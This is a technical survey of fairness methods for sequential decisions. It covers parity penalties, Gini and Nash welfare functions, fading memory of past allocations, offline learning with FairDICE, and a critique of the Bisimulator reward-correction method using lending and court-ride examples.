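Unlike a bonus for each loan, an objective that scores the whole policy can express a preference for a small gap between groups. In the loan example, a bank that gives a share $p$ of its loans to group B earns $1-0.4p$ per period. Suppose a regulator charges it for the absolute gap between the groups' shares, perhaps once a year on the basis of the year's totals. The bank then maximises

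$$1-0.4p-\lambda\,|1-2p|$$

If the weight $\lambda$ is above 0.2, the even split is the single best policy. The penalty falls until $p$ reaches one half and then rises again, so the bank has no reason to move past an even split. If $\lambda$ is below 0.2, every loan still goes to A.

### Utilities that include parity

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, develop this idea into a general method. Stakeholders first state how much they value the possible outcomes and how much they value equal spending on different groups. The method then finds the policy with the highest utility within a budget. Let $X$ be what the decision-maker knows about a person, $\pi(X)$ the action, $Y$ the outcome and $c$ the cost of the action. The utility of a policy is

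$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(X,\pi(X),Y)\bigr]-\sum_g \lambda_g\,\Bigl|\mathbb{E}[c(X,\pi(X))\mid g]-\mathbb{E}[c(X,\pi(X))]\Bigr|$$

and average spending $\mathbb{E}[c(X,\pi(X))]$ must not exceed $b$ per person. The first term is the value of the outcomes. The second charges $\lambda_g$ for each dollar by which average spending on group $g$ differs from average spending on everyone.

Their running example is a programme that offers people free rides to court. In the United States, a person who misses a court date may be arrested and jailed for weeks. The function $r$ could assign a value to appearing in court and a smaller value to receiving a ride. It could give both more weight for people who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail.

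A policy here is a table of probabilities $v_{x,k}$ that a person of type $x$ receives action $k$. The expected value of the outcomes is a weighted sum of these probabilities, $\alpha\cdot v$, and so is each group's spending gap before one takes the absolute value, $\beta_g\cdot v$. Only the absolute value keeps the problem from being a linear program. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues remove it with a standard trick, an extra "slack" variable $d_g$ for each group:

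$$\max_{v,d}\;\alpha\cdot v-\sum_g\lambda_g d_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad -d_g\le\beta_g\cdot v\le d_g$$

along with the budget and the usual rules for probabilities. If the gap is −2 dollars, the constraints force $d_g$ to be at least 2. The objective charges for every unit of $d_g$, so the solution sets it to exactly 2, the absolute gap. With 1,000 types of people, ten groups and five actions, ordinary software finds the best policy in one or two seconds. The same step works for repeated decisions with known dynamics if Wen and colleagues' time shares take the place of $v$.

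The method also covers other preferences, such as equal average outcomes or a target share for each group, as long as they enter the objective through absolute values. Using squared gaps instead gives a quadratic program, which takes more computation. Without any restriction on the utility, finding the best policy is NP-hard. To prove this, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assign each person a whole number and set the utility to 1 if the numbers of the people who get help sum to zero, and to 0 otherwise. Any method that always found the best policy would also solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. This utility is artificial, but the proof rules out a fast method that works for every utility.

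### Rides to court

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used 22,283 cases that the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, handled between 2017 and 2019. They estimated from the earlier cases how likely each client with a 2019 court date was to appear without help. They assumed that rides cost $5 per mile and that everyone who gets a ride appears. The obvious policy is to give rides first to the clients for whom a dollar adds most to the chance of appearing. This favours people who live near the courthouse, whose rides cost less, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away than its white residents. With a budget of $80,000, the policy would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

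A further simulation tested the penalty when the programme had to learn by trial which clients benefit from a ride or a transit voucher. The budget was $5 per client and the penalty weight was 0.004. Without the penalty, three learning algorithms spent between $2.19 and $3.36 less on the average Vietnamese client than on the average client. The penalty narrowed this gap to between $1.21 and $2.21, a reduction of between a third and a half. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove guarantees that require no more data with the penalty than without it, because the costs are known in advance and only the effects of help are uncertain. This would no longer hold if the penalty concerned recall, which depends on outcomes.

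In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) simulated a city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates. They found that a $10,000 budget for rides could produce at most 730 additional appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides reduced the total to 710. This is an average loss of about one appearance per percentage point, though the first few points probably reduced appearances less than the last few. They argue that no single trade-off between total appearances and an equal share of rides is correct.

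For the 2021 paper, the team asked 136 Americans to make a similar choice. They read about a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, and picked an allocation of rides from a chart of the trade-off. The vast majority would give up some court appearances to offer more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred to give Black clients about half of the rides, but preferences varied widely within each party.

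No such ride programme was running, so the figures of $7.40 and $5.38 show how a plausible objective can produce a disparity, not that any agency has produced one. The number of appearances would be lower if some people missed court despite having a ride. The poll had 136 respondents, so its percentages have a margin of error of about eight points, and some people may have chosen an even split simply because it looks natural. The poll is good evidence that people disagree about the trade-off and that many accept some loss for equality, but much weaker evidence about what weight a real programme should use.

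### Constraints that every decision-maker would reject

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint partly because a constraint can hurt the groups it is meant to help. Their 2023 paper illustrates this with diabetes screening, which benefits patients whose diabetes risk is above about 1.5%. In American survey data, 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients exceed this threshold. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the cutoff to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then undergo tests whose drawbacks outweigh the benefits, while an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a useful test.

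Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove a more general result about constraints that refer to cause and effect. They imagine a college with a limited number of places and a range of decision-makers, all of whom value an applicant at

$$u(x)=P(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{applicant belongs to group 2}]$$

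The decision-makers differ only in $\lambda\ge 0$, the weight they give to diversity. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit equal shares of both groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal shares among those who would not. For almost every population, any policy that satisfies this rule is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means that these decision-makers would all prefer the same alternative policy that fits within the same number of places. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternative produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

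The reason is roughly that the rule imposes too many conditions. All the decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within a group, so an efficient policy sets one cutoff for each group. The number of places links the two cutoffs, so choosing one determines the other, but the rule imposes two equations. The college can generally satisfy both equations only by rejecting some applicants in favour of weaker ones from the same group, which none of the decision-makers wants.

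Another family of rules, path-specific fairness, requires that decisions stay the same on average if applicants' race were different but the change affected only, for example, their test scores. In the simulated example, an applicant with any given score might have had any other score under a different race, so the only policy that satisfies the rule admits everyone with the same probability. Such a lottery is dominated, because a college that admits half of its applicants this way could instead admit the best-prepared half of each group, which would produce more graduates and leave diversity unchanged. It could then give up a few of those extra graduates to admit slightly more of group 2, and would still have both more graduates and more diversity than under the lottery.

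This argument doesn't count against all parity constraints. Decision parity and recall parity each impose one equation, which a pair of cutoffs can satisfy. In a synthetic version of the court example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a rule with equal error rates was efficient, although it was optimal for a different weight from the policymaker's. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that, for a wide range of group fairness measures, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's utility use group-specific cutoffs, even when parity is only partial. For some measures, the cutoffs are upper limits, which favour people less likely to succeed. Nilforoshan and colleagues also note an exception among the causal rules. This rule requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated, and it can be efficient, though not in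 some common cases where group 2 has lower average graduation rates.

The theorem also depends on whose preferences count, and it leaves out anyone who values the rule itself, for instance because they believe equally promising applicants have a right to equal chances. It proves that a better policy exists, but not that a college would choose it if the constraint were removed. A bank that cares only about profit has a $\lambda$ of zero, so without a constraint it may ignore parity entirely.

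### Who sets the weight

The main objection to a penalty is that it guarantees no particular level of parity. In the version of the loan example where B's applicants differ, each would earn the bank between 0.2 and 1.0. If the bank picks the best of them, its average profit is $1-0.4p^2$. With a penalty weight of 0.1, B gets 25% of the loans, and with any weight of 0.2 or more it gets exactly half. If the penalty is on the squared gap instead, a weight of 0.2 gives B a third of the loans, and no weight, however large, gives it half. A regulator would need to know how profitable the applicants are to calculate these shares. If B's applicants became less profitable, a weight of 0.1 would leave a larger gap without any rule being broken.

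A designer who uses a penalty weight chooses how much of the main objective to give up for a smaller gap between groups, and the size of the gap follows from that choice. A constraint instead sets the largest gap allowed, whatever loss in the main objective that requires. Requiring exact parity therefore means accepting any loss, and probably few respondents in a poll about rides would do so if it meant hundreds fewer appearances. But Ramirez and colleagues' point about accountability applies here, because an outsider can check a limit on the gap more easily than a weight inside an objective.

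In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) argue that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and that valuation is therefore "inherently contested and political". Nilforoshan and colleagues concede that it's hard to elicit people's preferences over outcomes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers pairs of realistic scenarios and inferring how much weight they give equality from the ones they pick. Policymakers then don't have to state that weight as a number, but the method doesn't settle whose choices should count.

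Another option is to postpone the choice until the trade-offs are visible. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) keep performance and each fairness measure as separate objectives. Each fairness objective is the negative of the absolute gap, so a score of zero is perfect. A single neural network learns many policies, and stakeholders then choose among those that no other learned policy beats on every objective. The framework covers fairness between demographic groups and between similar individuals.

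They tested it in two simulations. In one, a company builds a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population and should treat men and women equally. In the other, a credit card company decides which transactions to check for fraud and should treat customers from two continents equally. In the hiring simulation, policies optimized only for performance already had small group gaps, and the multi-objective policies achieved high group fairness with only a minor loss of performance. The trade-offs in fraud detection were larger, especially for recall parity. In both settings, a policy could treat the groups equally and still treat similar individuals differently.

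The hiring result is encouraging, but that simulation contained little conflict between performance and group parity. The learner also received feedback on every decision, including whether rejecting an applicant was correct, which a real employer wouldn't know.

### Welfare functions

Parity penalties look only at the difference between groups, so a policy can score better because it makes the better-off group worse off. A *welfare function* instead combines the returns of several groups or people into one number. The sum of the returns is the utilitarian version and the lowest return is the egalitarian one. Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The *generalized Gini function* sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average, with the largest weight on the lowest return:

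$$W(u)=\sum_{i=1}^n\omega_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)},\quad \omega_1>\dots>\omega_n>0,\quad\sum_i\omega_i=1$$

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this function because it has three properties they want in a measure of fairness. Welfare rises if one group's return rises and the others stay the same. Welfare doesn't change if groups swap returns. Welfare also rises when some return moves from a better-off group to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer is smaller than the difference between their returns.

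Suppose one policy gives two groups returns of 10 and 2, while another gives them 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, 12 against 11. The Gini function, with a weight of 0.7 on the lower return and 0.3 on the higher, ranks the second policy higher, because its welfare is $0.7\times 5+0.3\times 6=5.3$ and that of the first is $0.7\times 2+0.3\times 10=4.4$.

For two groups, the function turns out to be a parity penalty in another form. If $\omega$ is the weight on the lower return, then

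$$W=\text{average return}-\left(\omega-\tfrac12\right)\times\text{gap}$$

In the example, $6-0.2\times 8=4.4$ and $5.5-0.2\times 1=5.3$. Since $\omega$ is less than 1, the penalty weight is always less than one half, and this limit prevents the function from rewarding losses. The bank in the earlier example could approve everyone who would repay, with average score gains of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, or approve 40 people in each group, with gains of 0.4 in both. The second policy makes group 1 worse off without helping group 2. A parity penalty still ranks it higher if the weight $\lambda$ is above 0.5, because the first policy then scores $0.6-0.4\lambda$, which is less than the second policy's 0.4. No generalized Gini function ranks the second policy higher. A designer who wants equality even when it requires such losses has to use a penalty or a constraint.

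The function also equals the smallest of several weighted sums, one for each assignment of the weights to the groups, so adding a slack variable again turns the problem into a linear program when the dynamics are known. When they aren't, the learner needs other methods, because by Skalse and Abate's result, no single per-step reward can reproduce such a ranking.

Siddique and colleagues propose three such methods, but their study concerns fairness among objectives rather than demographic groups. In one simulation the "users" are two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, and a fair policy keeps both populations healthy. The other two simulations involve collecting different resources and advertising seven products. Their methods achieved higher Gini welfare than existing ones in all three. The mathematics carries over to groups of people, but the experiments don't show how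 well the methods would work for lending or hiring.

### Average welfare and the welfare of averages

When outcomes depend on chance, "welfare" can mean either the welfare of the groups' expected returns or the expected welfare of their actual returns. Suppose a bank has money for one new branch, and a coin toss decides whether it opens in A's district or B's. The group that gets the branch has a return of 10, and the other has a return of 0. Each group's expected return is 5, so the Gini welfare of the expected returns is 5. But whichever way the coin lands, the Gini welfare of the actual returns is $0.3\times 10=3$, so the expected welfare is 3.

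A smaller shared branch that gives both groups 4 for certain has a welfare of 4 in either sense. A designer who maximises the welfare of expected returns would choose the coin toss, while one who maximises expected welfare would choose the shared branch. The welfare of expected returns measures whether the groups had fair prospects, and expected welfare measures whether they ended up with fair results. If the welfare function favours equality, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. The difference is small if the bank tosses a coin for each of thousands of small loans, because the totals come out nearly even, but it matters a lot for a few large decisions.

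Siddique and colleagues prove that random policies can achieve at least as much welfare of expected returns as deterministic ones, and sometimes more. This does not imply that random policies lead to more equal results.

### Remembering past decisions

A policy that aims for fairness over a period also needs its state to include how much each group has received so far. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, one recipient has already received 10 and the other nothing. One action now gives 10 to the second recipient, and another gives 5 to each. With Gini weights of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger, a learner that counts only future rewards scores the first action at 2 and the second at 5. If it also counts past rewards, the totals are 10 and 10 after the first action, and 15 and 5 after the second. The scores are then 10 and 7, so the first action is better.

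These totals grow without limit. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

$$Z_t=\gamma_p Z_{t-1}+u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit in step $t$ and $\gamma_p$ is between 0 and 1. If the benefit is at most 1 per step, $Z_t$ can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma_p)$, which is 100 for $\gamma_p=0.99$. With that setting, the influence of a past benefit halves every 69 steps. Suppose a learner tracks two groups for 10,000 steps and rounds to whole units. Full totals have about 100 million possible combinations, and fading ones about 10,000.

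Kumar and Yeoh tested this on ten individual agents, not demographic groups. At each step, a central allocator gave two items to two of the agents. Two of the ten consistently had more to gain from the items than the others did on average. The allocator's reward depended mainly on changes in either Nash or egalitarian welfare. With full totals, it learned to share fairly when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an allocator without memory. With fading totals, it kept inequality low at 10,000 steps too. A short memory ($\gamma_p=0.9$) was enough for Nash welfare, while egalitarian welfare needed a longer one (0.99). Each allocator trained for a million steps, so 10,000-step episodes allowed only 100 per allocator. More training or rescaled totals might have helped the allocator with full totals, but under equal conditions fading clearly made learning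 easier.

Fading also changes the goal, which Kumar and Yeoh consider partly an advantage. If Alice is alone for ten steps and then Bob arrives, an allocator with full memory gives Bob everything until he has caught up, even though nobody treated him unfairly. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people give less weight to the distant past. Fading is harder to defend for demographic groups. With $\gamma_p=0.9$, a refusal 44 rounds ago has only 1% of its original weight, even if the applicants are still poorer because of it. A designer who wants to correct such lasting harm would do better to include the state gap in the objective.

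Cimpean and colleagues face the same choice in FAReL, where they compute gaps over a sliding window of recent decisions or with declining weights. They point out that fairness over a long window doesn't guarantee fairness over a shorter part of it, or vice versa.

### Learning fair policies from existing records

Trial and error on real applicants is risky, so a designer may want to learn from past records alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, present what they describe as the first method that does this for nonlinear welfare functions. If $d$ is the share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action, and $J_i(d)$ is the return for objective $i$, FairDICE solves

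$$\max_d\;\sum_i u_i\bigl(J_i(d)\bigr)-\beta\,D(d,d_{\text{data}})$$

Each $u_i$ is a function with diminishing returns, such as the logarithm for Nash welfare. $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour, because predictions become unreliable away from that behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the weight on $D$.

The method learns a weight for each objective along with the policy. At the solution, the weight equals the slope of $u_i$, which for the logarithm is one divided by the return. An objective with a return of 2 gets twice the weight of one with a return of 4. Without the second term, fixing these weights in advance can produce the same ties as a fixed bonus. The second term breaks the ties, and Kim and colleagues prove that the fixed weights then lead to the same policy as the learned ones. But a designer would first have to find those weights, and trying many combinations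 becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

In the simplest experiment, an agent moves through four connected rooms with three goals, each a separate objective. The data consist of 300 random walks. Jain's index measures how equal the returns for the three goals are. It ranges from one third, when one goal gets all the return, to 1, when all three returns are equal.

| Policy | Total return | Jain's index | Nash welfare (sum of logs) |
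|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks in the records | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 |
| Maximises total return | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 |
| FairDICE, maximises Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 |

FairDICE achieved almost perfect equality while losing about 5% of the total return. Kim and colleagues also tested it on records from simulated robots with competing objectives such as speed and energy use. In five two-objective tasks, its Nash welfare was similar to or better than the best that three other methods reached across 30 weightings. The method works only for welfare functions with diminishing returns, and its results depend on the quality of the records and the choice of $\beta$.

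None of these experiments involved demographic groups, and a bank's records would be harder to learn from than a robot's because they lack outcomes for rejected applicants. If the bank used to reject most of group 2, a large $\beta$ would also keep the new policy close to that practice, while a small $\beta$ would make the policy rely on predictions about applicants the bank has little experience with.

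## Learning reward corrections from differences between groups

A designer who uses a penalty or a welfare function must decide in advance how much weight to give equality. In December 2024, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues proposed learning a change to the reward from data instead. Their method, *Bisimulator*, compares what a decision-maker earns from people at similar ranks in different groups, and corrects the reward to shrink the difference. It can also change the information the decision-maker receives. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the corrected reward without any fairness constraint. Because the method keeps updating the correction during training, it can in principle favour whichever group is behind, which a fixed bonus can't do.

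### A distance based on rewards and next states

In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if an outside observer could never tell them apart by their behaviour. Two states of an MDP are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Real states rarely match exactly, so a *bisimulation metric* replaces this yes-or-no test with a distance. For two people $i$ and $j$, who may belong to different groups, the distance under a given policy is

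$$d(i,j)=|R_i-R_j|+\gamma\,W_d(P_i,P_j)$$

Here $R_i$ is the average reward that the policy earns from person $i$ in the current round, and $P_i$ is the probability distribution over that person's next state. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where $d$ measures the distance between states.

Suppose a bank lends in every round to one person from each group. It earns 0.6 per round on average from the person in group 1 and 0.2 from the person in group 2, and neither person's state changes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the equation becomes $d=0.4+0.9d$. Because $d$ appears on both sides, one calculates it step by step, starting from zero. The first step gives 0.4, the second gives $0.4+0.9\times 0.4=0.76$, and later steps approach the solution, 4. The bank's discounted returns from the two people are 6 and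 2, which also differ by 4.

Now suppose that in each round the person in group 2 has a 10% chance of moving to a better state, in which the bank earns 0.6 per round from then on. This better state is at distance zero from the state of the person in group 1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore $0.9d$, the equation becomes $d=0.4+0.81d$, and $d$ falls to about 2.1.

The oldest version of the metric, from 2004, compares two states under every possible action and uses the action for which they differ most. Bisimulator uses a version that Pablo Samuel Castro introduced in 2020, which considers only what the current policy does. Castro proved that the distance between two states is at least as large as the difference in their expected returns. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues extend this result to groups by treating a person's group as part of the state:

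$$|V^\pi(s_i,g_i)-V^\pi(s_j,g_j)|\le d\bigl((s_i,g_i),(s_j,g_j)\bigr)$$

where $V^\pi(s,g)$ is the expected return from a member of group $g$ who starts in state $s$. The proof works by induction. If the bound holds for the next states, the Wasserstein term covers any difference in future returns, and the first term covers the difference in current rewards.

The distance can be much larger than the difference in returns. Suppose the bank earns 1 from group 1 and nothing from group 2 in odd years, and the reverse in even years. The rewards always differ by 1, so the distance is 10, but the discounted returns are 5.3 and 4.7. Like a penalty on the gap in each round, the metric counts every temporary difference, even if later differences in the other direction offset it.

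Another theorem states that minimising the distance leads to return parity. Its proof first shows, correctly, that the gap between the groups' returns is at most the average distance between their members. It then assumes that this distance can be made arbitrarily small, because Castro proved that the step-by-step calculation converges. But the calculation converges to the true distance, which may be large, as it was when the steps approached 4. The theorem therefore shows only that if a designer makes the distance small, the return gap will be small too.

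A policy can treat two people differently even when the distance between them is zero. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two states in which the policy chooses different actions, but whose distance is zero because their average rewards happen to be the same. Similarly, a bank could approve everyone in group 2 who has a 60% chance of repaying, but only half of the people in group 1 who have a 70% chance. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 1, the bank earns an average of 0.2 per applicant from both. Zhang and colleagues propose averaging the absolute difference in reward over all pairs of actions instead, which gives such cases a distance above zero. Bisimulator's theory uses the older definition, so it concerns return parity and does not guarantee decision parity or recall parity.

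### How Bisimulator works

Bisimulator replaces the original reward with

$$R(s,a,g)=R_{\text{original}}(s,a)+\alpha\,C(s,a,g)$$

where $C$ is a neural network that produces the correction and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The current policy makes decisions, and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The algorithm divides each group's records into quartiles and pairs the lowest quarter of group 1 with the lowest quarter of group 2, and so on. It matches ranks because the groups may have few scores in common.
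3. It adjusts $C$ slightly to reduce the average absolute difference between the corrected rewards of paired people.
4. It tries 300 changes to the observation dynamics and keeps those that bring the predicted next observations of paired people closer together.
5. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy using the corrected reward.

In the lending simulation, the bank earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 1 when a borrower defaults. A person with a score of 5 has a 70% chance of repaying, and one with a score of 3 has a 50% chance. If the algorithm pairs a group 1 applicant with a score of 5 and a group 2 applicant with a score of 3, the bank earns an average of 0.4 on the loan to the first and 0 on the loan to the second. Adding 0.4 to the reward for the group 2 loan would remove the difference.

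The observation step works by trial and error because the algorithm can't calculate directly how the distance depends on the settings. For each trial, it collects new decisions and trains a model that predicts a normal distribution over a person's next observation. The distance between two normal distributions has a simple formula.

In lending, Bisimulator can adjust how much the displayed credit score changes after a repayment or a default, separately for each group. The true score, which determines the chance of repayment, still changes as before. Bisimulator learned to raise the displayed scores of group 2 more after a repayment and to lower them less after a default. As a result, the gap between the groups' displayed scores became much smaller than the gap between their true scores.

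### Results in lending and admissions

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested Bisimulator with two standard learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and chooses the highest. They compared Bisimulator with three versions of PPO that build a fairness requirement into training: ELBERT-PO, A-PPO and Lagrangian PPO. They trained each method from 10 random starting points, or seeds, and evaluated every resulting policy in five episodes. The table shows results for the admissions task and the simpler lending task, in which repayment depends only on the credit score.

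| Method | Lending: return | Lending: credit gap | Lending: recall (group 1 / group 2) | Admissions: return | Admissions: recall (group 1 / group 2) | Admissions: social burden, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3869 | 3.02 | 0.95 / 0.42 | 194 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 1.83 |
| PPO with Bisimulator | 3583 | 2.24 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 192 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.18 |
| PPO with Bisimulator, reward only | 3568 | 2.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 191 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.16 |
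| ELBERT-PO | 3636 | 2.28 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 202 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.22 |
| A-PPO | 3366 | 2.31 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 172 | 0.88 / 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3440 | 2.52 | 0.94 / 0.72 | 152 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 1.30 |

In lending, Bisimulator closed the recall gap and reduced the credit gap by about a quarter, while the bank's return fell by 7%. The results with DQN were almost the same. Bisimulator raised DQN's recall from 0.97 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 2 to 0.99 in both.

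In the version of the lending task where repayment also depends on hidden conscientiousness, PPO's return was slightly higher with Bisimulator than without it (2116 against 2013), while DQN's was slightly lower (2086 against 2131). In a test with ten groups, where ordinary PPO had a recall gap of 0.55, Bisimulator closed the gap, but the return fell by about 5%.

ELBERT-PO, the best constrained method, did about as well as Bisimulator in all the lending tests and somewhat worse on recall in admissions. Bisimulator's clearest practical advantage is that it works with different learning algorithms without modifying them, whereas ELBERT-PO and A-PPO depend on the internals of PPO.

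The variant that changes only the reward did about as well as the full method. The observation step might add little because the average corrected rewards of the two groups can't differ by more than the average difference between paired people, whatever the transition dynamics are. If the reward step removes the differences between pairs, it also makes the groups' average corrected rewards equal, without the observation step. The reward-only variant would also be far easier to use outside a simulation. With the full method, a real bank would have to lend to new applicants under 300 different settings before each update of its policy.

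### Perfect recall by approving everyone

A bank can achieve perfect recall in both groups by approving everybody, and the published parameters imply that Bisimulator's bank approved almost everybody. In the simpler lending task, even people with the lowest score have a 30% chance of repaying, so the bank can't reject many applicants without rejecting some who would have repaid. Its recall rounds to 1.00, so even if it rejected only people with the lowest score, it rejected at most about 1.5% of a group's applicants. If it approved all 10,000 applicants in an episode, its return of 3583 corresponds to about 6,800 repayments and 3,200 defaults.

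This cost the bank little because a default loses only as much as a repayment earns. Loans to the worst applicants lose 0.4 each on average, and most applicants are better than that. A flat bonus of slightly more than 0.4 per loan, the same for both groups, would make every loan profitable on average in the round it is made. It would probably also produce perfect recall, without a bisimulation metric or any information about groups. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare Bisimulator with many methods, but not with a flat bonus or a rule that approves everyone, so their results don't show whether the metric contributes anything beyond encouraging the bank to lend more.

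Lending to everyone had some benefits in this simulation. Ordinary PPO already approved nearly all reliable applicants in group 1, so the smaller credit gap under Bisimulator probably reflects higher scores in group 2. But on average, loans still hurt the people with the lowest scores, and recall doesn't measure this harm. The remaining credit gap of 2.24 is also large on a scale from 1 to 7.

A newer lending simulation shows that equal treatment of this kind may do little to reduce a state gap. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics from American income data. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth, and people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received loans. They gave an ordinary learning algorithm six different fairness objectives. Under five of them, it ended up approving nearly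 every applicant. Approval rates were then almost equal, but men applied more often and their wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. At the end, the average wealth of the groups differed by more than 3,100.

Palit and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm that accounts for how its policy affects future applications. When it maximised only profit, the final wealth gap was 1,181. Adding a penalty on the recall gap barely changed this, because the policy soon reached equal recall and the penalty then had no effect. A penalty on the wealth gap reduced it to 47 and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. They didn't test Bisimulator, and the sizes of these gaps depend on their assumptions about who applies. Still, the comparison suggests that a designer who cares about the state gap should include it in the objective, which Bisimulator doesn't do.

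In admissions, too, a recall of 1.00 in both groups implies that the college admitted almost everyone, so nobody would need to pay for a higher test score. The social burden of 1.18 in group 2 presumably remains because simulated applicants buy higher scores at random, even when they don't need them. The return of 192 is another reason to suspect that the published payoffs are incomplete. Under those payoffs, a college that admits everyone should earn about 550, a reward of 1 for each applicant who would graduate.

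### Parity in the corrected reward and in the original one

The theorem about returns applies to the reward used in the metric, which in Bisimulator includes the correction. Suppose again that loans earn the bank 0.4 on average in group 1 and nothing in group 2. A correction of 0.4 for each loan to group 2 makes the corrected rewards equal, but if the bank keeps making the same loans, its real profits from the two groups differ as much as before.

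More generally, let $J_g$ be the original return from group $g$, $J_g^{\text{corr}}$ the corrected return and $C_g$ the discounted total of the group's corrections. Then

$$J_1-J_2=\bigl(J_1^{\text{corr}}-J_2^{\text{corr}}\bigr)-\alpha\,(C_1-C_2)$$

If the corrected returns are equal, the gap in the original returns equals the difference between the groups' total corrections. Only a change in the policy can reduce this gap, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the correction will produce such a change.

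Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues nevertheless write that unconstrained optimisation satisfies the fairness constraint in the original MDP. They don't report returns by group, but their lending results allow an estimate. Each point on the credit score raises the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, and therefore the bank's expected profit per loan by 0.2. The reward-only variant finished with a credit gap of 2.22. If group 1 has higher scores at every rank, as seems likely given its better start, this gap equals the difference between the average scores. The bank then earns about 0.44 more per loan to group 1 than to group 2 at the end of the episode, which is large compared with its average profit of 0.36 per applicant over the whole episode.

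The policy therefore almost certainly fails return parity as the paper defines it, with the bank's profit as the reward. It satisfies return parity if the reward is instead the applicant's benefit, counted as 1 per loan, because everyone gets a loan. This measure seems closer to what most people would want from a fair bank, but Bisimulator's correction isn't designed to equalise it.

### Corrections that cancel the original reward

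Many corrections can remove the same difference. With average profits of 0.4 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, Bisimulator could add 0.4 to the reward for loans in group 2, subtract 0.4 from the reward for loans in group 1, or combine the two. Adding encourages lending to group 2, while subtracting leaves the bank with no reason to lend to either group. The correction objective gives these options the same score because it counts only the difference between the groups and doesn't penalise the size of the correction.

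In the extreme case, the correction could cancel the expected profit of every loan, which would make all the distances zero and every lending policy equally good. A bank that rejects every applicant also has distances of zero, even with the original reward, because it earns nothing from anyone. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a general version of this result in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*. With the weights used here, no distance can exceed the largest difference in average reward between any two states, divided by $1-\gamma$. So when a policy earns the same average reward in every state, all distances are zero, even if people's lives develop very differently.

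Some features of Bisimulator make complete cancellation less likely. The algorithm adjusts the correction only once per policy update, so the policy can respond before the correction has changed much. The correction also can't depend on whether a borrower repays, so it can offset the average profit from a loan but not the difference between a repayment and a default. But the correction's weight $\alpha$ is 5 when the learner is PPO, so even a modest output from the network can outweigh an original reward of 1.

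In the experiments, the correction didn't cancel everything, since a bank with no reason to prefer any decision wouldn't approve almost everyone in every run. The correction must have favoured lending in some way, but the objective doesn't explain why it did so instead of discouraging loans to group 1. A different starting point for the network or a different task might give another result. A designer could rule out the most destructive solutions by penalizing the size of the correction, but would then have to choose a weight for that penalty.

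### Displayed scores and real prices

In lending, Bisimulator's observation step changes only what the bank sees. But the change may have little effect on a bank that learns from its own profits, because the policy in the experiments also receives the applicant's group. Suppose people in group 2 with a true score of 3 now have a displayed score of 4. A bank that maximises its original profit can learn that group 2 applicants with a displayed score of 4 have a 50% chance of repaying, and treat them as it did before.

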